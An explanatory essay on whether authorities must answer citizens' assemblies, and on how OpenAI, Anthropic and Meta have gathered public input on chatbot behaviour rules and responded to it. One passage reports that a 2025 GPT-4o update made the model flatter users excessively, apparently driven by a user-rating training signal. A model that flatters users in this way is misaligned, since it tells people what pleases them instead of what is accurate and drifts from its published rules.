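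One reply is that the members are ordinary people, so the public can trust them to think as it would. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders who see the participants as "people like them" tend to support the mini-public and its outcomes. But the fact that some people are willing to defer does not show that others should have to. Lafont also points out that members disagree. If 60 of 100 members vote for a proposal and 40 vote against it after hearing the same evidence, an outsider cannot tell from her resemblance to the members which side she would have taken. This objection is much weaker when the vote is 90 to 10, which is another reason to require large majorities.

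Lafont has more difficulty answering the objection that people already obey laws whose reasoning they never followed, because elected parliaments pass them. She replies that voters choose between parties with known programmes and can remove a government afterwards. This control is limited, since governments often do things that were in no manifesto and voters cast one vote on all issues at once, but residents have even less control over an assembly.

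Lafont thinks assemblies are useful when they show the rest of the public what people might conclude after looking into an issue. Campaigners can then use those conclusions to challenge settled opinion, and voters can treat them like advice from a well-informed friend. On this view, the authority's reply matters mainly because the whole public can read it and join the argument.

### Landemore: representing people without an election

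Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that bodies chosen by lottery can legitimately make laws. Elections are only one way to choose representatives, and they favour people who are confident, well connected or rich. A lottery, with members replaced often, gives everybody the same chance of holding power. In her view, voters need not choose the individual members if they have approved the system, for example in a referendum on a constitution that creates a citizens' chamber. Landemore also wants outsiders to be able to follow the proceedings, submit proposals and force a referendum on a law they dislike, so that they don't have to defer blindly to the members' decisions.

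Landemore makes a strong argument for a kind of institution that hardly exists yet. The typical citizens' assembly meets for a few months to answer a question that a government wrote. No electorate has approved it, and people do not have an equal chance of being selected. So the argument does not show that an ordinary council should have to follow the recommendations of an assembly it convened.

Members of the French climate convention voted on measures in large blocks, and most of them had not helped to draft the measures. If the results had been binding, France would have had laws that most members had not examined closely. Lobbyists would also have had much more reason to try to influence the members and their expert advisers. Landemore could fairly answer that deputies also vote on texts they have not read and meet lobbyists every week, and that giving assemblies more time and better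 staff would reduce both problems.

The objection about budgets is harder to answer. An assembly on care homes hears only about care homes and does not have to decide whether the money should come from schools or buses, and an assembly on schools might recommend spending the same money. Somebody has to choose between the two recommendations. A permanent chamber with a general remit could do that, but a series of separate assemblies can't.

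### Setälä: the duty to justify

The political scientist Maija Setälä argues that elected politicians should keep the final decision but have to publicly justify departing from a mini-public's advice. This avoids Lafont's objection, because voters can still remove whoever decided. It also makes it harder for a government to adopt the proposals it likes and ignore the rest. A reasoned refusal can also include budget arguments that the assembly never heard.

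Authorities in Berlin and Scotland had duties to respond to their climate assemblies, but the assemblies changed almost no decisions. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* raises a deeper worry: legitimacy requires citizens to actively demand justification from the government, and mini-publics that serve the authorities can sideline these demands. A minister who persuades an assembly's 50 members in a closing meeting has not yet justified the decision to other residents.

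Setälä's approach therefore needs somebody to keep challenging the reasons. In the Netherlands, members of the climate assembly met ministry staff in February 2026 to discuss the government's answer before it was final. According to Mehr Demokratie's *'Your voice has been heard'* (2026), the members are to monitor the government and the lower house for a further year after the closing meeting planned for November 2026. This gives them more influence over the reply than a letter would, though they still cannot do anything if they find a reason inadequate.

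Members in East Belgium can also respond to the parliament's reasons, and the French members scored the reasons they were given out of ten, but their disapproval had no consequence in either place. It could instead trigger a referendum. For example, if the town council refused the lower speed limit because it would delay the buses, the residents could meet again to consider that reason, and 80% of them would have to reject it to trigger the vote. The council could still refuse for a good reason, and the assembly could not impose anything on the town. But a weak reason would lead to a public referendum campaign, so the council would have more incentive to check the bus timings first.

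### Stronger designs and their results

British Columbia has come closest to taking politicians out of the decision. Before its citizens' assembly met in 2004, the provincial government promised a referendum on any new voting system the assembly recommended. The promise suited electoral reform, because the politicians who would otherwise have decided owed their seats to the existing system. Ministers did not rewrite the assembly's proposal before voters decided on it.

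Politicians in British Columbia had set the 60% threshold that the assembly's proposal narrowly missed in 2005, so 42.3% of voters were enough to keep the old electoral system. A high bar may be justified for a rule that will govern every later election, although nobody had asked voters to approve the old system by 60%. Support fell to about 39% in a second referendum in 2009. Ontario copied the design, including the threshold, and its assembly's proposal won about 37% in 2007.

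An automatic referendum thus guaranteed these assemblies a public vote on their proposals. Irish assemblies have no such guarantee, because ministers decide whether to hold a vote and on what wording. A referendum also answers Lafont's objection, since everyone has a say, and the Irish experiment suggests that the losers would accept the result more readily. But an assembly is poorly placed to campaign, since its members have finished their work and have no budget. Holding a referendum on each of 159 proposals about biodiversity would also be absurd.

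From 2016 Paweł Adamowicz, the mayor of the Polish city of Gdańsk, convened assemblies of about 60 residents, the first of them on how the city should prepare for heavy rain. He promised to carry out every recommendation that at least 80% of the members supported. Such a promise suits smaller questions that a mayor can act on directly, such as drains and emergency services. It would work less well for a measure that needed new money from the city council or a change in national law. Accounts of what the city did afterwards come largely from people who helped organise Polish assemblies, so it is hard to say how much the city would have done anyway.

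The 80% rule protects residents from the whims of a small majority, but it also gives members who want their proposal to be binding a reason to weaken it until enough doubters agree. The proposals that pass will then tend to be those the mayor would have found easiest to accept. The rule also gives little protection when members vote on proposals in blocks. An 80% threshold would have excluded hardly any of the French convention's blocks.

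Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021, and it can write a citizen bill that the city council must vote on. In July 2024 the council adopted the first one, a set of 20 measures on homelessness. Councillors could have rejected or amended it, but only in public and with the residents' text in front of them. This is roughly what President Macron's "without filter" promise would have meant if he had kept it.

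The adoption is weaker evidence of influence because the residents prepared the bill with help from the city administration. Proposals that the city would have refused may have been dropped during the drafting, as happens when politicians sit with residents in Brussels. It is also only one bill, on a subject where few councillors would want to be seen voting no.

Binding or nearly binding recommendations seem most justified where politicians have a personal stake in refusing them, as with voting systems, or where the question is narrow and the authority controls the means of carrying them out. For most other subjects, a reasoned refusal is easier to defend, provided it leads to a recorded vote or another round of questions.

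### What constitutions allow

Even an authority that wants to be bound may have no power to bind itself. Under Article 33 of the Belgian constitution, all power comes from the nation and must be exercised in the way the constitution lays down. In the German-speaking Community, an elected parliament and a government exercise it. A decree that gave a citizens' assembly the final decision would transfer a power that the parliament has no right to give away.

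Belgium has applied this principle strictly to referendums. In 1985 the Council of State, which advises on whether draft laws are lawful, concluded that a binding referendum would be unconstitutional. It also objected to a consultative one because it thought politicians would find the result hard to ignore. Belgium had to amend its constitution in 2014 before its regions could hold even consultative votes. If a vote of the whole electorate cannot bind a parliament, the recommendations of 50 residents drawn by lot cannot either.

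France and England have similar limits. The French constitution voids any binding instruction to a member of parliament, so Macron could have sent the convention's texts to deputies unaltered but could not have ordered a vote in favour. English law forbids a public authority to commit itself so rigidly in advance that it can no longer consider the case in front of it. The strict form of "respond or explain" should be compatible with this rule, because the authority can still refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons.

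These limits apply to the outcome and leave a lot of room to bind the procedure. A parliament can oblige itself to debate a recommendation, vote on it by a certain date and publish its reasons, and East Belgium's decree does much of this. A legislature could also amend the constitution to give assemblies more power, as Landemore's argument would require, but the politicians who stood to lose that power would have to vote for the amendment.

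### Why politicians prefer advice

Researchers surveyed politicians and stakeholders before and after the Citizen Climate Parliament, a mini-public in the Belgian province of Luxembourg, and carried out 28 interviews. Most welcomed the mini-public as long as it remained consultative, and only a few wanted its recommendations to be binding.

The interviewees held four views of what a mini-public is for. Some took an elitist view, which leaves decisions to those in office, and others an expert view, which gives priority to specialist knowledge. A third group valued mini-publics as a way to reconnect politicians with citizens, for which good advice and a real conversation are enough. Only the fourth group, which hoped to reinvent democratic decision-making, had an obvious reason to want binding results.

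These views were related to how far each person agreed with the mini-public's recommendations, so they were not purely a matter of principle. It is easier to trust citizens' judgment when they have endorsed your policy. Seeing assemblies work may therefore not persuade politicians to grant them more power, since politicians may be judging the recommendations rather than the method.

Support in principle can also disappear when politicians have to vote. In Flanders, a large majority of parties had spoken in favour of letting citizens initiate assemblies whose recommendations would go to parliament for deliberation, but the Flemish parliament rejected the concrete proposal in 2018, as Van Dijk and Lefevere note.

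## What have AI developers done with public input on how their models should behave?

AI companies that have consulted the public have kept the final decision for themselves, as politicians who convene citizens' assemblies nearly always do. Since 2023, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Meta (which owns Facebook) have each asked ordinary people how chatbots should behave. None promised beforehand to respond to each point people raised, though OpenAI later published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions.

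### What the rules are and how they reach a model

A chatbot's manner comes largely from the later stages of training, when its developer rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others. Model behaviour rules are the published document in which a developer sets out these choices. OpenAI first published its rules, the Model Spec, in 2024. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

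According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), each rule in the Model Spec has an authority level. Neither users nor app developers can override hard rules, which mostly forbid things, such as helping someone build a bomb. Defaults apply unless someone asks for something else. For example, ChatGPT should not normally be abusive, but it should make fun of a user who asks it to. Public input matters most for the hard rules, because users can't change them.

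The wording of the rules can affect what a model learns, so if the public gets a sentence changed, models may well behave differently. In Anthropic's original method, constitutional AI, a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and those choices steer the training of the model that people use. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, instead trained models on synthetic documents about a set of rules before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models that then received identical training could still end up with different values if the documents had described different rules.

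A model may carry on as before after its developer adopts a new rule. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users excessively, which OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, discourage. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models keep to their developers' rules, reports that OpenAI attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By that account, users' feedback had helped to pull the model away from the published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully reflect the Spec, partly because training lags behind changes in the text.

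### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic came closest to letting members of the public write the rules. In 2023 it ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to steer new technology. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

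The participants voted on one another's proposals, which gave them more control over the agenda than an ordinary survey would. But they did not hear from experts or discuss anything with one another, so this was not a citizens' assembly. Polis groups people who vote alike, and it found two groups. The researchers kept the statements that were popular in both, merged duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements as instructions a model could use.

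Requiring agreement across groups, like requiring 80% support in an assembly, keeps out proposals that only a narrow majority wants, but it also leaves the hardest questions unresolved. Some participants wanted an AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and others wanted the reverse. Neither position went into the public constitution, so the company would still have had to decide this itself.

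The public constitution shared about half of its ideas and values with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid.

Anthropic then trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine kinds of social difference, with the largest reductions for disability and physical appearance. The two models' political leanings were similar. This is only one experiment, with small models, but it gives companies less reason to object that rules written by the public would make a model worse.

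When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this experiment to the model's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights. By the standard Pfeffer applied to climate assemblies, this probably counts as real influence, since the idea came from the participants and was missing from Anthropic's own list. But Anthropic added only one principle out of dozens, and it did not explain case by case why it left the others out.

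In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of short principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasoning behind the behaviour Anthropic wants. The company said it had sought comments from experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. It described no new public-input exercise like the one in 2023. The values Claude is to weigh include fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups, which reflects the aim of the disability principle, but participants from 2023 would struggle to trace any sentence to their input.

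### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by paying other people to design consultations. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, and nearly a thousand teams applied. The recipients later demonstrated their work at an online event. OpenAI lists Ariel Procaccia, a Harvard computer scientist who had worked on the fairer lottery algorithm for citizens' assemblies, among the people involved.

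One grant went to the group behind the Meaning Alignment Institute, which consulted 500 people sampled to represent the US population. The institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes the topics as deliberately divisive, such as how a chatbot should respond to a user asking for advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would want a good adviser to pay attention to. Participants then compared pairs of the resulting values and judged whether moving from one to the other would make somebody wiser. Their answers form a network, which the institute calls a moral graph. The values that most others lead towards count as the wisest for that situation.

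Under this method, values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top although nobody had labelled them experts. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. These figures are very high for a subject like abortion, but they measure satisfaction with the process. East Belgium has shown that satisfaction can be high even where the authority refuses many recommendations.

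OpenAI had funded this research without committing to use it. In January 2024 it set up a Collective Alignment team, which OODA Loop, a technology news site, described as an outgrowth of the grants. The team was to build a system for collecting the public's views and "encoding" them into OpenAI's products, and OpenAI promised to run pilots that would use the grantees' prototypes in steering its models. A member of the team later introduced its work in a talk hosted by OpenAI by asking whose values AI should reflect and who should decide.

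The first result that OpenAI linked to the Model Spec came a year later. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and says that early insights "directly informed some modifications". It does not identify the modifications, so outsiders cannot check the claim. OpenAI also said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

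### A thousand people rank answers

OpenAI's main exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), followed in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed conversations on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India and Kenya. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

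In *CoVal*, a follow-up from OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report that each participant saw between 5 and 20 questions that a user might put to a chatbot, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons and rated a set of criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10. They could also write their own criteria, but only the person who wrote a criterion saw and scored it, whereas on Polis a good idea from one person could win the support of hundreds.

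OpenAI also chose the topics. Its staff based the questions on a dozen principles in the February 2025 Model Spec that people might reasonably dispute, including fairness, empathy, neutral refusals, erotica and the targeted manipulation of political views. They did not include the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, an app developer and a user disagree. Participants did not read the Spec itself.

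To compare people's rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of answers, as it did in the follow-up, a random ranking would have agreed about half the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

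The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches public opinion. As OpenAI points out, the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants partly because of that training. Many of the rules are also loose enough to support several rankings. For example, careful readers could disagree about what the rule that the model should generally help with requests from any point on the opinion spectrum requires of a particular answer.

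#### Who turned rankings into rules

OpenAI derived proposed changes to the Spec from the participants' rankings in two ways; the participants proposed none themselves. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept whatever made the ranking model agree more often with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or had no bearing on each change. The researcher found, for instance, that people would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

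OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against changes already in progress, safety policy, practical constraints and risks not visible in the rankings. The research team revised the proposals along the way. OpenAI did not show participants the final versions, and it lists this as a limitation of the study because its interpretation "may not perfectly match their intent".

When 685 of the original participants came back for the follow-up study, OpenAI gave them new chatbot answers to rank. It could have given them a second questionnaire with the proposed wording and the reasons for rejecting any changes. That would have made the study more like the East Belgian meetings at which assembly members respond to the parliament's opinion.

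#### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI sorted proposals into clarifications of what the Spec was already meant to say and changes of principle, where participants wanted something the Spec ruled out. It adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. Two outside summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same account of the main decisions.

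| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the subject | Adopted as a clarification | The old wording left room for doubt |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fits OpenAI's intended stance, but needs more research and safeguards |

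The adopted change is small. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", which could have been read as excluding a speech for one named candidate. The new text allows content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies to any politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. So a model can write a speech urging people to re-elect their mayor, but should not write a version designed to exploit the fears of elderly widows in one district.

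In Vrydagh's scheme for classifying the influence of a mini-public, a clarification like this would be "continuous", since OpenAI uses the term "clarification" only for changes that fit its existing principles. It is therefore weak evidence that the public changed OpenAI's mind. The clarification may still have been useful, because models follow rules imperfectly and an ambiguity can cause many needless refusals.

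Both of the other proposals concerned rules near the top of the hierarchy. Mowshowitz's newsletter analysis of the February 2025 version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the ban on targeted political manipulation and the limits on erotica among the platform rules, which outrank anything a developer or user asks for. OpenAI had said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules, especially platform rules. Similarly, the British government mostly refused select committee recommendations that called for strong action. OpenAI's caution is sensible, because a mistake in a platform rule affects everyone and users cannot correct it.

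OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content is fairly convincing. A participant ranking four answers to one user's question sees a single person asking for help with a leaflet, while OpenAI has to consider what happens if a campaign sends a million such requests and gets a different message for each voter. OpenAI adds that its participants judged each behaviour without weighing it against other principles. But OpenAI could simply have explained these concerns to participants. A citizens' assembly would have heard from election experts and campaigners before it voted, and might have dropped the proposal. If it had still supported tailored content, OpenAI would have needed a better reason to refuse.

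OpenAI's answer on erotica resembles the European Commission's replies that postpone a decision, because the company agreed in principle but gave no date. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from that December, but the company missed that date. Since OpenAI had already intended to allow erotica for adults, it would have been hard to credit the change to the study even if the company had made it promptly.

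OpenAI mentioned these two refusals because they "stood out", so there may have been others, and it did not say how many proposals it considered. An acceptance rate would mean little in any case, because the company's own staff and models wrote the proposals.

### From the study to the October 2026 Spec

OpenAI continued to use the 2025 data. Hitzig and colleagues removed unclear or irrelevant criteria and published the rest, about 15,000 covering 986 questions. This full version includes criteria that conflict. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per question that don't conflict with each other. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often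 reflects the biases of the dominant views in the group.

They then tested whether the criteria could predict what people prefer. They asked 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries to rank fresh answers to 140 of the questions. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, an individual agreed a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The criteria predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. A developer could use such criteria to see where its models depart from what most people want, but they would be a poor guide to what any particular user wants.

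This work commits OpenAI to very little. OpenAI published the criteria as a research tool and noted beside each example that the criteria reflect participants' views, not its own. But it also released the data, which most governments that consult the public do not do. Outsiders can look up how participants answered the questions about political persuasion or erotica and judge how strongly they supported the proposals OpenAI refused.

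By March 2026 OpenAI presented public input as one of several influences on the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI says that public feedback, collected through forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", has led to many changes. It does not say how many came from each source. A proposal from 1,000 participants in 19 countries therefore goes through the same process as a complaint submitted through a feedback form.

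On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the revision to its models' growing abilities, since they now take more consequential actions and need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also removed most of its detailed guidance on style and kept a strong default that the model should approach questions objectively. Participants in the 2025 study had agreed with the principle of objectivity, but it was already in the Spec when they were consulted.

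It is harder to say what became of the 2025 decisions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts, judged them "philosophically and practically similar" and found the red-line principles unchanged. The rule on political persuasion and the limits on erotica therefore probably carried over with little change. Under the new Spec, a user can still ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not choose a side by guessing which one the user would like.

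Mowshowitz noticed other changes at least as important as the clarification of the political rule. OpenAI moved a rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions from the top level to one where users can override it. It also removed a section in which it asked the model to "love humanity". Mowshowitz regrets both changes. According to an AI model he consulted, the first made no practical difference, and OpenAI may have good reasons for the second. An assembly's view on both would still be interesting, but the 2025 study covered neither.

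Constantin reports that OpenAI invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance struck in its new Model Spec. Anyone can reply, and without the lottery used to select a citizens' assembly, most who do will be people with strong views and time to read a long technical document. OpenAI has not set a date for responding.

### Meta's community forums

Meta's participants talked to one another in deliberative polls, which the company ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the population answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how people's opinions change once they know more about a subject. In 2022 Meta and Stanford held such a forum on bullying in virtual reality,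 with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries.

Their first forum on generative AI took place in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants considered how chatbots should give advice and interact with users. Majorities in each country thought a chatbot should be able to use a person's past conversations to improve its answers, and that it could behave in a human-like way, provided people knew about it. In a second forum, in 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

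Participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals that the organisers have written. They don't draft recommendations or vote on a report that a company would then have to answer, so the company can easily treat the results as market research. Meta published the findings and said they would inform its work, but it did not give a decision and a reason for each proposal.

Comparing Meta's later products with the forum's views reveals little about whether the forum influenced them. In January 2025 Meta gave its chatbot the ability to remember things users had told it in earlier chats. This is close to what the participants had approved and would count as uptake. But OpenAI had begun testing a similar feature in ChatGPT nearly a year before, and Meta would very probably have followed its competitor without any forum. In October 2025 Meta announced, and told users, that it would also use their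 conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertising. The forum's majorities had supported using past conversations for a different purpose, to improve a chatbot's answers. Meta had no duty to explain how its decision related to the participants' views.

In late 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a joint forum on AI agents for companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Sharing a forum spreads the cost and makes the findings harder to dismiss as one company's publicity. It also makes it less clear which company, if any, owes the participants a response.

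### Mostly surveys, with a few published reasons

| Exercise | Participants | Did they deliberate together? | Who wrote the proposals? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 in the US | No, but they voted on each other's statements | Participants, edited by researchers | One principle in Claude 3's constitution |
| Meaning Alignment Institute, funded by OpenAI, 2023 | 500 in the US | No, a chatbot interviewed each one | Participants, with a chatbot's help | A method and a paper |
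| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Yes | Organisers | Published findings |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | No | OpenAI's staff and models | At least one clarification, two refusals with reasons |

Anthropic's participants supplied proposals but did not discuss them, while Meta's discussed proposals that others had supplied. Members of a citizens' assembly do both, then vote on a text that everyone can compare with the reply to it. Participants in OpenAI's study did neither, but OpenAI gave the most detailed public response of the three companies.

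The lack of deliberation also weakens a company's reasons for rejecting public input. If people spend only a few minutes on each survey question, the company can always reply that they did not consider the wider risks. That may be true, as it probably was of political targeting, but the company designed the survey. OpenAI concedes that people need more context and time to deliberate before their views can support bigger changes to the Spec. Until it gives them that time, it can refuse any demanding proposal for the same reason.

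OpenAI's two explanations are better than many of the replies that governments send to assemblies, because they name a specific risk and a specific piece of unfinished work that outsiders can ask about later. OpenAI gave them without a deadline, a legal duty or the risk of embarrassing a minister, so a company will sometimes give reasons simply to be seen to listen. But a voluntary explanation covers only what the company chooses to explain. OpenAI gave reasons for the refusals that stood out in 2025. When Anthropic replaced its whole constitution a few months later, it did not have to mention the 1,000 Americans who had written another one.

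## Could an AI developer be held to a duty to respond?

Meta has already promised one outside body, its Oversight Board, that it will answer recommendations by a deadline. The Board began work in 2020 and reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its members are academics, media veterans and civil society figures, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. They are appointed, not chosen by lottery, so the Board is not a citizens' assembly. But it has tested a duty to respond inside a large technology company for more than five years, and much of the record is public.

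### Which decisions bind Meta

People who have used up Meta's own appeals can take a decision about a post to the Oversight Board, which chooses its cases. The Board's rulings bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024). If the Board rules that Meta was wrong to remove a video, Meta has to restore it. If the Board also recommends changing the rule behind the removal, Meta can refuse.

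Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* page, updated on 7 August 2026, promises a public reply to each recommendation within 60 days. Meta sorts its replies into five categories. The table shows how it classed the 24 replies dated 2026 as of the 7 August update.

| Category | What it means | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing fully | Meta agrees and will do all of it, or has done so | 4 |
| Implementing in part | Meta agrees with the aim and will do related work | 11 |
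| Assessing feasibility | Meta has not decided | 3 |
| Work Meta already does | Meta thinks its existing measures cover the point | 4 |
| No further action | Meta refuses | 2 |

Meta refused only 8% of the recommendations outright, but it promised to carry out only 17% in full. The East Belgian parliament fully supported about the same share of its first two assemblies' recommendations (18%), though it openly refused a much larger share (22%).

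Meta can meet the deadline without deciding anything by classing its reply as "assessing feasibility". Of the 17 replies Meta dated between late July and early December 2025, ten were still in that category in August 2026, at least eight months later.

### How the Board keeps count

According to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) finds that Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board had made by then. That figure includes changes still under way and work that Meta says it already does, so it is closer to the share of recommendations Meta didn't refuse than to the share that changed its rules.

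In 2024, Meta adopted a recommendation from the Board to label content that people had made or altered with AI. Other platforms were introducing similar labels at about the same time, so Meta might well have done this without the Board.

The Oversight Board checks Meta's claims. Its *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* describes a separate category for cases where Meta reports that it has acted but publishes nothing to demonstrate it. The Board also grades each reply on whether Meta addressed every part of the recommendation, gave a concrete timeline and committed to action. These grades reward agreement more than good reasons, because a carefully argued refusal would probably meet only the first criterion, and the Board would grade it "not comprehensive", the same as an evasive reply.

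More usefully, the Board often says in advance what would count as implementation. It asked Meta to make its Content Library, a research tool, at least as useful as CrowdTangle, the tool it replaced. The Board would treat this as done when a survey showed that at least 75% of researchers and other users believed they could reasonably carry on their work. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation complete, citing improvements and continuing contact with users but no survey. Because the Board had published its test, readers can see that Meta did not report meeting it. Citizens' assemblies could easily do the same by attaching a test to each recommendation.

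### The January 2025 changes

In January 2025 Meta dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on describing women as "household objects or property". It also ended outside fact-checking in the United States and, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), stopped scanning its platforms proactively for less severe violations. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the old approach had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship".

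The duty to respond did not slow any of this down, because it begins only when the Board makes a recommendation. The Board answered in April with 17 recommendations. One asked Meta to identify how the changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people, reduce the risks and report every six months. Another asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy on hateful conduct. Meta replied to both on 20 June, within the deadline, that it was assessing feasibility, and its answer was the same in August 2026. A study of harms takes time, but deciding whether it is feasible to remove one word should not take 13 months.

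The Board also wanted Meta to compare fact-checking with its replacement, Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. At the end of 2025 Meta was still assessing that recommendation too. Meta did ask the Board how to extend Community Notes to other countries, and in June 2026 it promised to follow part of the advice. By then it had already replaced fact-checking with Community Notes in the United States.

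The Board's advantage over an assembly is that it keeps working after it makes a recommendation. In May 2026 Meta refused its request for a separate rulebook on AI-generated content. Four months later the Board called the company's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally* (2026). But the Board depends on money from Meta, which pays through a trust and has committed funds until 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The trust protects the Board from a sudden cut, but Meta could still let the funding lapse.

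### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale for how much power a company gives up in arrangements like this. The scale is modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The paper's running example is a company's rules on how its AI may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the company hands over | Rules on persuasion |
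|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
| L1 | A chance to inform the decision | The public recommends, and the company interprets |
| L2 | The drafting of a finished text | The text takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it in a way it fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The decision itself | The text takes effect unless it proves infeasible |
| L4 | The timing as well | A binding process starts automatically, for instance when the company is about to deploy a model |
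| L5 | Control of the system | Public bodies also decide when and how to revise the rules |

An ordinary duty to respond stays at L1, because the company still decides what to do with the advice. The scale therefore puts a company that answers every point on the same level as one that discards the report. The strict form of "respond or explain" is close to L2, since a recommendation takes effect unless the company publishes its reasons in time. L2 is somewhat more demanding, because the public process has to produce a text that the company can use without changes.

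Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's public constitution at L1. Participants supplied the ideas, but Anthropic decided how to merge and reword them and which to use in a deployed model. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set and published its criteria for editing, accepting and rejecting the ideas in advance. This would have given participants much more power without Anthropic having to consult more people.

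They put the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at L4 and its broader policy opinions at L1. They note that the Board was never meant to represent the public. A high level therefore doesn't make a process democratic. They also warn that moving up the scale with a poor process can bind a company to a bad decision.

### Four sources of a duty

A published promise is the easiest commitment to obtain from a developer. OpenAI, for example, could announce that it will answer each recommendation from a named assembly within 60 days. Journalists and former assembly members could check whether the reply arrived, but nobody could easily force the company to send one. American consumer regulators can act against companies that deceive their customers, but they would have to show that customers cared about the promise. If the company said its reasons were confidential, outsiders would have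 to take its word. It could also withdraw the promise at any time.

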